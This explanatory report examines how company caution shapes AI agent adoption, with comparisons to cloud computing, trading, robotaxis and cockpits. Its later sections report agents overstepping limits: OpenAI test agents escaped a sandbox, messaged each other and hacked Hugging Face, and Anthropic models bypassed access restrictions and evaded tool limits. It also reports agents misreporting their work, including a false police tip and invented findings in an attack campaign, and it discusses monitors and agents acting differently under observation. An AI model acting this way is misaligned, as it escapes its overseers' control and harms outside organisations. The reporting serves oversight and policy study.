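Gartner's forecasts are more modest and have dates. The firm predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. It also said in June 2025 that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. Neither date has arrived yet.

Both forecasts could come true at once. If companies cancel 40 of every 100 projects, the other 60 could still make many decisions. The 15% forecast will also be hard to check, because it depends on what counts as a decision. If each request counts as one, a refund agent that handles 2,000 requests a day makes more decisions than most head offices. Companies could pass 15% by automating small refunds and similar choices, while people still made every decision that could do serious harm.

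In July 2024, Gartner predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025. That deadline has passed, and the closest figure for checking the prediction is S&P Global's finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects had risen to 42%. Because this is a share of companies instead of projects and covers all kinds of AI, it can't show whether the 30% prediction was correct, but Gartner was probably right that many projects would fail.

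### What 272 experts expect

The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated competition among the most serious of 24 AI risks, with the same average severity as dangerous capabilities. If companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, or only a financial loss of over $100 billion.

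The study defines this risk as a race among AI developers or states, so the 16.6% does not cover competition among retailers. The experts may also have counted the same disaster under several risks, since an AI system released too early could have dangerous capabilities.

It is too early to check the estimate. If the risk were spread evenly over the five years, the chance of a catastrophe in any one year would be about 3.6%, so worried and unworried experts alike would expect a first year without one. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from competition lower, at between 5% and 10%, if companies and governments took practical precautions.

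## What happened with cloud computing and earlier automation

Nobody can check most forecasts about agents yet, but companies and regulators have hesitated over earlier technologies, and some of those cases are old enough to judge. Security staff raised much the same objections to cloud computing as to agents. Like agents, the machines used in share trading, driverless cars and airline cockpits took over decisions that people used to make. The cases differ in who hesitated and why, how long the hesitation lasted, what became safer in the meantime, and whether any limit remained.

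### Early fears about the cloud

Companies that use cloud computing rent storage, software or computing power over the internet from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, instead of running their own machines. In 2008 the research firm IDC asked 244 executives about cloud computing. Security was their top concern, ahead of performance and availability, according to *IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2* (2008). Some also worried that it would be hard to bring their systems back in-house.

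CRN's *IDC* reports that IDC repeated the survey in 2009 with 263 executives and found the same top three concerns. The fear that the cloud would cost more had risen from sixth place to fourth. Forrester, another research firm, surveyed more than 2,200 technology managers that year. Of those at large companies, 49% gave security and privacy as their top reason for not using the cloud, as did 51% of those at smaller ones.

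The most dramatic figure came from a third firm, ITIC, which announced that 85% of 300 corporations would not use the cloud in 2009 because they worried about their data. Computerwoche's *Survey casts doubt on cloud adoption* reports that 47% were not considering the cloud and the other 38% had not decided. ITIC had counted the undecided as refusals, much as Apono's 98% includes companies that only added scrutiny to their agent projects.

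Security was still the main worry five years later. In a 2014 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 39% of companies that already used the cloud said the risk of a breach limited how much more they would use it, according to Interoperable Europe's *Security risks limits growth of cloud services* (2014). Ponemon Institute's *Data Breach* (2014) reports on 1,059 European IT and security staff. Of these, 64% said that the cloud made their organisation less able to protect confidential information, yet 54% rated their own systems as no more secure than the cloud. They may have trusted the providers' machines more than their colleagues' use of them. (Netskope, which sells cloud security, paid for the survey.)

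### How fast companies adopted it anyway

Eurostat's figures cover companies with at least ten employees that pay for cloud services. The figures up to 2018 come from its *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018), and the latest come from its *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

| Year | All companies | Companies with 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19% | 35% |
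| 2018 | 26% | 56% |
| 2023 | 45% | 78% |
| 2025 | 53% | 85% |

The figures up to 2018 include Britain, which probably explains why EUbusiness gives a slightly lower 17.8% for 2014. Cloud use rose by about one percentage point a year between 2014 and 2016, and by nearly four a year after 2018. Growth has not levelled off, so if security fears limit how many companies will adopt the cloud, adoption has not reached that limit yet.

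The companies that worried most were also the ones that adopted most, so those fears may not explain the slow start. Among cloud users in 2014, 57% of large companies cited the risk of a breach, compared with 38% of small and medium-sized ones (Saran, 2014). Over the next four years, cloud use rose by 21 percentage points among large companies and by only 6 among small ones. Worry may partly result from use, since a company that keeps its data in the cloud has more reason to think about who could steal it. Likewise, a security chief who tells a survey that they are worried about AI agents may work at a company that is deploying them quickly.

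Companies that stayed out of the cloud often did so because they lacked information or expertise. When Statistics Finland (2014) surveyed Finnish companies that did not use the cloud, 42% called this an obstacle, compared with 28% for data security and the uncertain location of data, and 26% for cost. Differences between countries also suggest that security is not the main obstacle. In 2025, 79% of Finnish companies paid for cloud services but only 18% of Bulgarian ones did, although both can buy from the same large providers.

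Security fears may still have affected what companies moved to the cloud first. In 2014, 66% of companies using the cloud had their email there, and 31% had their finance or accounting software there. By 2025, those shares were 85% and 58%. Cloud use also grew, so the share of all companies with email in the cloud rose from about 13% to 45%, and the share with finance or accounting software there rose from about 6% to 31%. If companies had planned to keep that software in-house, many later moved it.

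AI is spreading faster than the cloud did. Cloud use in the EU rose by 7 percentage points in the four years to 2018, and AI use rose by about that much between 2024 and 2025. If the cloud's slow spread gave providers time to improve their security, agent developers may have much less time.

### What hesitant buyers obtained

Many early cloud users reduced the risk by using a private cloud, which runs on machines reserved for one customer. Out-Law reports that in 2014, 19% of companies used the cloud and 7% of all companies used a private one.

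Providers also added controls that cautious buyers wanted. From 2009, Amazon let customers isolate their own section of its network and require a second proof of identity at login. It opened a separate region for the US government in 2011, and in 2013 it added a log of administrative actions and dedicated devices for storing a customer's encryption keys. Customers generally had to choose these controls and set them up correctly.

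Until 2011, each US federal agency that wanted a cloud service had to check the service's security separately. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) let agencies share the work. A provider documents how it meets a standard list of security controls, an outside assessor tests them, and the government approves the service. Other agencies can then reuse the results. The provider must keep reporting weaknesses and undergo a new assessment every year.

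FedRAMP replaced a general reluctance to use cloud services with a specific approval requirement, which has lasted. Congress wrote the scheme into law in 2022. But approval was often slow and expensive, and in 2025 the government began redesigning the scheme to automate more of the checks.

Some agencies used cloud services without FedRAMP approval. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2019 that 15 of 24 major agencies did not always use FedRAMP, and that one had 90 cloud services without its approval. The 24 agencies had also more than doubled their approved uses in two years, from 390 to 926, so the scheme covered a growing share of the work, but not all of it.

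Approval did not guarantee security either. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments, even though Microsoft's government email service had FedRAMP approval. A single failure at the provider exposed all of them, much as one fault in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of agents. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid extra for detailed logs. Microsoft later gave more customers those logs at no extra charge.

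### Capital One, Snowflake and the value of waiting

Capital One moved to Amazon's cloud earlier and more fully than most banks. In March 2019 an intruder used a misconfigured firewall to get temporary credentials, which gave access to far more stored files than a firewall needs. The intruder copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. A bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud.

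Many companies give agents too much access in the same way. Amazon's service had worked as designed. That November, Amazon released a version that makes the trick much harder, but existing customers had to switch it on.

Five years later, thieves stole data from customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses data in the cloud. They logged in with passwords that malicious software had collected from other computers, some as early as 2020, rather than breaking into Snowflake itself. The accounts did not require a second proof of identity. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. The thieves took records of calls and texts for nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers.

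There seem to be no public figures comparing breach rates by the year companies moved to the cloud, so the best evidence on late adopters is how these thefts worked. By 2024 the cloud was an established technology, and multi-factor login was an old, cheap defence that cyber insurers already commonly required. A company that had waited ten years to join Snowflake could still have its data stolen if it didn't turn on multi-factor login.

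Late adopters of cloud services benefited when the provider turned on a protection by default. In an invented example, thieves hold working passwords for 20 of a provider's customers. If 40% of customers have chosen multi-factor login, the thieves can enter about 12 accounts. If several years of warnings raise that share to 60%, they can still enter about 8. If the provider turns on multi-factor login for everyone and only 5% switch it off, they can enter about one. Snowflake made multi-factor login the default for people using new accounts in October 2024, so a customer who joined in 2025 was safer than one who joined in 2023, without being any more careful.

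Keeping systems out of the cloud didn't always protect data either. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax lost data on about 147 million Americans through software that it ran itself and had failed to update. One breach on each side isn't enough to show which approach is safer on average, but the Equifax breach does show that a company avoiding a new technology keeps the risks of the old one, such as the mistakes refund clerks make at a retailer that hasn't automated refunds.

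### Share trading and automatic limits

The New York Stock Exchange long kept people in charge of most trades. It let computers fill small orders and left the rest to specialists, who matched buyers and sellers on the exchange floor. The exchange argued that this got customers better prices. Its members also owned it until 2006, and many of them made their living on the floor.

Electronic rivals were much faster. The exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets. The average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. A new federal rule had also favoured exchanges that filled orders automatically. The exchange kept losing customers after automating most of its trading by 2007, so slowness cannot be the whole explanation. But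 the human limit disappeared within a few years of serious competition.

Regulators responded with checks that work at the machines' speed. The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker to have automatic controls that test each order before it reaches an exchange, but doesn't require a person to approve each one. The controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

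Knight Capital, a large trading firm, had no such check. In the summer of 2012, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran obsolete code that kept sending orders. Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading, and staff were supposed to watch the positions on a screen. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. In terms of the loss formula for the refund agent, the error was ordinary, but the speed of the orders and the 45 minutes it took to stop them made it ruinous. Investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged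 with a rival the following year.

The rule was already in force, but it did not prevent Knight's loss. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. Three years later it fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for limits that were far too loose. Merrill had allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. A retailer could make the same mistake by setting its refund agent's cap at $5,000, high enough that it never blocks a refund.

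### Driverless cars after Cruise

In 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian. Cruise lost its California permits both because of the accident and because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused it of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on the taxi service.

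Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, hardly slowed down. Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

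The cars also seem to be getting safer. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% further. The rate fell from roughly 10 collisions per million miles to 6. The state counts any contact, however minor, so the figures are weak evidence about deaths or serious injuries. Staff still help the cars remotely. They did so about 162,000 times in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second.

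Freeways have been the main exception to Waymo's growth. Waymo took its cars off them in the spring, and in June it recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It began returning to freeways at the end of July, after more than two months. Hubbard estimates that weekly rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level, and suggests that the pause contributed. Weekly rides then rose by about 24% in September.

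In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Three cars had entered restricted construction zones, and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Two new recalls followed within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, and was still working on a fix.

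Waymo's own pause was a good example of deployment caution, because it gave up rides to deal with a known fault. But it resumed service before it had fixed the fault, perhaps because it believed that the June fix had worked. It is also unclear whether a 2025 software update stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses that had stopped for children. Federal regulators are examining this, and most of the incidents reported to them happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

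The freeway ban shows how a regulator can restrict one dangerous use while the rest of a service grows, but it is too recent to count as a lasting limit.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

Large airliners once had a third crew member, the flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. As manufacturers automated that work around 1980, the main American pilots' union fought to keep three people in the cockpit. A presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two could fly the new jets safely. The Boeing 747-400 of 1989 needed a crew of two, down from three on earlier 747s. Flight engineers kept working on older aircraft until airlines retired those planes, so the change took decades to reach the whole fleet.

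Aircraft manufacturers now want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet, or in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. In a study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody can currently show that flying the cruise with one pilot is as safe as flying it with two.

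One problem is a pilot who falls ill. In one simulation study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras and heart-rate monitors are not yet as good as a colleague at noticing, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. The sleeping pilot also cannot take over at once, because people may think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In simulator tests, most pilots had difficulty waiting for a fixed recovery period before getting involved.

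Another problem is that nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. In one test, the pilot flying chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could replace all the checks a second pilot makes. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots take one about every two hours and the proposed solo periods last up to two and a half hours.

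EASA accepted that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It will concentrate on new safety technology in aircraft with two pilots, and consider smaller crews only if experience with that technology proves the benefit. Like Dayos's restriction on its IT agent, this delay has no end date, but airlines cannot decide to end it themselves.

Unions also support the limit. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argued to the UN's aviation body that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. The transport workers' federation, ITF, calls smaller crews cost-cutting sold as innovation in its *Safety Starts With 2* campaign. Both represent people whose jobs are at stake, but the EASA study supports them on this question. Their predecessors lost the earlier dispute over keeping the flight engineer, and may have been wrong.

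Some small jets show what can happen when a regulator relaxes the rule requiring two pilots. For 40 years the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citations alone. It withdrew the permission in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500*). Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that Citations with one pilot had twice the accident rate of those with two. People who fly alone may also be less experienced than professional crews, so the missing pilot may not explain the whole difference.

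The FAA found that training providers had kept incomplete records and falsified others, and it denied or withdrew 13 of 14 providers' exemptions. A condition that looked strict had become weak in practice. A certificate for AI agents could weaken in the same way if evaluators competed to be lenient. The FAA's reversal may not last. By October its administrator supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

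### What distinguishes the limits that lasted

| | Who hesitated, and why | How long | What became safer | What limit remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Security staff, who feared data theft | Security was still the top worry in 2014, but use grew throughout | Encryption, logs, login checks, outside assessments | Approval for services used by US agencies |
| Share trading | The New York exchange and its floor traders, over prices and jobs | Until about 2007 | Checks on each order | Automatic order limits, required by law |
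| Driverless cars | Regulators and some developers, over crashes | Still continuing | Fewer collisions per mile at Waymo | State permits; a freeway ban in California |
| Airline cockpits | Pilots' unions and regulators, over crashes and jobs | About a decade for flight engineers on new jets; still continuing for the second pilot | Automated monitoring and warnings | Two pilots on airliners |

In every case where a limit lasted, someone outside the company enforced it. Companies gave up their own limits when rivals or customers made them expensive, as the New York exchange did, or when they thought a problem was solved, as Waymo did. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and a legal limit is easier to find in the records than a company's quiet decision to keep a person in charge. But the pattern is consistent with the evidence on agents, where the strongest support for a permanent human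 role comes from jobs in which an outsider requires it.

The burden of proof also matters. Manufacturers have to show that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two; EASA does not have to show that it is dangerous. Rutten and colleagues repeatedly note that manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems that were supposed to help. If regulators had to prove danger, the same lack of evidence would have favoured the smaller crew. Similarly, a retailer's manager puts the burden on the clerks by asking whether the agent has caused any trouble, and on the agent by asking whether it has made fewer mistakes than the clerks do.

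Safety limits are more likely to last when they cost little per order or per customer. An automatic check on a share order costs almost nothing per order. A second pilot is expensive, but many passengers split the cost. In an invented example, if a pilot costs $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 people, each passenger pays $2 an hour, whereas a $2 check by a clerk would take 5% of a $40 refund. Rutten and colleagues also expect no economic benefit from solo cruising under current limits on pilots' working hours, so airlines have less reason to press for it than the manufacturers' interest suggests.

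None of these limits preserved human control for its own sake. Regulators stopped requiring a flight engineer once machines could do the work, but kept requiring a second pilot because no machine could yet do that job. They never required people to approve each share order. With coding agents, Anthropic's classifier has already caught many more dangerous commands than human approvers did. Aviation is therefore a good argument for an independent check on agents, but a weaker one for requiring a person to do the checking.

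### Where agents differ from all four

Each earlier technology had a fairly narrow job. A trading program sends orders, an autopilot flies a plane, and a rented server only runs what its customer puts on it. An agent can issue refunds and also rewrite the refund software if it has access to both. Engineers can set sensible limits on a share order because it has a price and a size. They can do the same for a refund, but not for every command an agent might run on a computer.

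A test also reveals less about an agent than about an engine monitor or an order router, because an agent may behave differently during an evaluation. EASA's plan to learn from years of flights with two pilots works because supervised flights show how the equipment normally behaves. Supervised refunds would show how an agent normally behaves too, unless it acted differently when it could tell that a clerk was watching.

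Agents do such varied work that it is also unclear who would enforce a limit. The SEC knows which firms send orders to exchanges, and aviation regulators know which aircraft carry passengers. But an agent that works for a retailer's refund desk, legal department and warehouse falls under several authorities, none of which covers all its work. Rules for particular actions may be easier to enforce than rules for agents. The market-access rule, for example, already covers a broker's orders whether a person or a program sends them.

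## Agents that company caution does not reach

A retailer's approval steps, security review and insurance conditions apply only to agents the retailer has decided to run. Employees who set up agents without permission avoid some of these checks, but their employer can still find these agents and switch them off. Ordinary companies have no say over the agents that AI laboratories run in their own tests, that people run on their home computers or that attackers use.

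### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack flawed software, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and had left off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its public products (OpenAI, 2026).

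The trouble had started two months earlier, during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent that should have been working alone leaves a message for others |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Security staff open an investigation after an outage, and the tests later resume |
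| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face and 54 days after one first reached the internet. One OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not realise how serious this was. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

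These agents had level 5 autonomy, but for weeks nobody watched them closely enough to use the off-switch. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Some broke into other companies' systems to look for solutions. Most of them already had the answer that OpenAI's scoring required, so breaking in did not improve their results.

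The known damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Outside experts disagreed about how careless OpenAI had been. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, says in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that companies have run such tests for years and that only the models' abilities have changed. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought OpenAI had neither contained nor monitored the agents well.

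OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and put more computing power into monitoring agents' written reasoning. It also locked away the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs. OpenAI mostly responded with engineering, as Replit did after its agent deleted a database, but it also accepted slower research. This was real caution, but it came after the harm, and OpenAI alone had decided to run the test without the usual safeguards.

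### Anthropic's tests

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The models might have believed they were attacking a simulation. Anthropic checked this by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, and its model Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also points out that its agents did not work together or hide what they had done, and that some tried to stop.

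Milder problems also arose in everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

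Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did little damage, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Because the police had to deal with the tip, Anthropic had no loss in its accounts to alert it, unlike a retailer that overpays refunds.

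Anthropic then cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It had already responded to the summer's incidents with a classifier that detects an agent trying to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). Cutting off access protects outsiders immediately, but customers will use these agents on the real web, and tests on an imitation of it may miss faults that those customers then discover.

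### People who run their own agents

Meta and OpenAI both sell personal agents, Muse and Dots, that can read a person's email, order goods and pay bills. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, security expert Hed Kovetz says he would love such help but does not trust any agent on the market with his email or bank details. He thinks the companies rushed their agents out without enough security.

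Few people can check an agent as thoroughly as a company can. Suppose a security review costs $4,000. The refund agent handles about 700,000 requests a year, so the review costs the retailer less than a cent per request. A person whose agent saves them $300 a year would not pay for the review. Individuals therefore depend on the settings the developer chose and on limits set by the services their agents deal with, such as a bank's cap on payments, which applies whether a person or an agent sends the money.

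Most harm from a personal agent falls on its owner, who has good reason to be careful. But millions of people may use the same agent. If an attacker finds a message that makes it hand over passwords, the total loss could be enormous even if each owner loses only a little, and a cautious retailer could not prevent it.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. They cannot take a published copy back, see what people do with it or force anyone to keep its safeguards.

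The Republican chairs of two House committees concluded in a report of 20 November that American companies of all sizes are adopting Chinese models of this kind because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

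Ordinary companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash can still have their security staff review an agent built on a downloaded model, but they lose the protection the developer would otherwise provide. For example, Anthropic switched on a new classifier for every customer at once with auto mode. The developer of a downloaded model cannot do that, so the company using it has to notice the problem and install the fix itself.

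Caution can also lead companies to use downloadable models. Some firms in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study used them to keep confidential data on their own computers. Hugging Face used its own open models to investigate the July attack. A ban on downloadable models would therefore also remove some useful protection.

The greater danger comes from people who want to remove the safeguards. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its own models' hacking ability soon. Once they do, better containment at OpenAI would no longer prevent a similar attack, because anyone could run equally capable agents elsewhere.

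### Criminals and governments

Attackers intend to harm their victims, so the usual reasons for caution do not apply to them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing.

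Even these attackers kept some approval steps, and Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at four to six points in each campaign. The agent sometimes claimed to have found things it had not. Unreliability limits what both criminals and retailers can do with agents, and better models will remove that limit.

The Hugging Face break-in gives an idea of what comes next. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that, before anyone knew who was responsible, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. A criminal could not easily have copied the attack in July, because it took an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, and the agents that did most of the damage used an enormous amount of computing power. Both obstacles will shrink as open models improve and computing gets cheaper.

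Developers can still monitor and close the accounts of attackers who use their services. Anthropic banned the accounts it found in 2025. An attacker with a downloaded model has no account to close, so potential victims have to rely on their own defences.

### Can customers make laboratories more careful?

Companies may have more influence over these agents than it seems, because they pay for much of the AI labs' work. Reuters reported in October 2025 that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If enough of them insisted on safeguards, Anthropic would have to listen, and its other users might benefit too.

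Product defaults are the best evidence that company caution slows agent autonomy. Anthropic let its Enterprise customers opt in to auto mode instead of switching it on for them, and cautious buyers got cloud providers to offer better controls. But a setting that only large customers get does not affect the agents that everyone else uses.

Contracts protect buyers against copyright claims, but OpenAI caps what it owes them, which shows that they have not persuaded it to accept much of the loss its agents could cause. Buyers have even less reason to bargain on behalf of strangers whom the agents could harm.

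Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that market pressure can make laboratories safer, and calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His main evidence comes from employees who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He adds only that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He has reason to want market pressure to work this way, because it would justify building powerful AI in order to make AI safer.

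Revenue figures do not show what customers asked for, and businesses also pay for speed. A retailer that spends $60,000 a year has no bargaining power on its own. Thousands of such retailers would have to want the same safeguard to have any.

Customers also have little reason to care about the agents in this section. OpenAI said that the July incident had not affected customer data or its products, and it had never planned to sell the research model that did most of the damage. A careful buyer can test the refund agent it is offered, but it does not see the laboratory's experiments on next year's model. Customers have a modest influence on products, but there is hardly any evidence that they influence laboratories' internal work.

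### A wait at the source

Amodei has proposed that after a developer trains a model much more capable than earlier ones, it should have to wait before using that model to improve the next. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each model builds a better one without human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may be possible soon, though it is not yet. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

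A cautious retailer limits what one agent may do, while the wait would slow the arrival of stronger models for everyone, including individuals and attackers. But the wait would not take any permissions away from existing agents. Because it covers only research on later models, a developer could still sell the new model in the meantime.

The 60-day wait would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either. OpenAI was training and testing its models, and developers could still do both during the wait. Safety tests would probably fill much of that time, so developers would also need better containment.

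Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, about a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei recommends for the industry. He calls it an experiment and says the wait may get longer. The company has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

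Anthropic seems to be making use of the delay. It is moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total suggests the company had a lot of work to catch up on, though the count doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

### Is the wait long enough?

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is far too short. He assumes that humans will lose control of AI after six more generations of models. Six waits add up to 84 days, even if all progress stops during each one.

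Progress would not stop, because researchers could continue with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the effect with the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Wait after each model | Delay if research stopped, over six generations | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
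|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 126 days |

A rough formula shows why the estimates are so much lower:

delay = number of waits × length of each × share of research speed lost

If research goes two thirds as fast with the older model, each 60-day wait sets it back by only 20 days, and six waits set it back by 120.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require waits of almost six months. The true figure is probably higher, because in Gould and Bostock's results each day of a 14-day wait adds 2.6 days of delay, while each day of a 60-day wait adds only 2.1. These figures depend on a forecasting model that its makers revise every few months, but the reason for the shortfall holds whatever the model's details, as long as the previous AI is nearly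 as useful as the new one.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to the slowdown. He would pause AI research now and use the time to negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

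Other critics object to who is asking for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the proposal may be sincere but notes that the leading laboratories would also benefit from time to deal with the effects of their own rapid progress. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves.

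Self-interest is a good reason to let a public agency set the length of the wait, as Amodei proposes, but a weaker reason not to wait at all. The wait would hold back the leading developers most, because they train the most capable models, though small developers might struggle more with the risk assessments and audits in the same plan.

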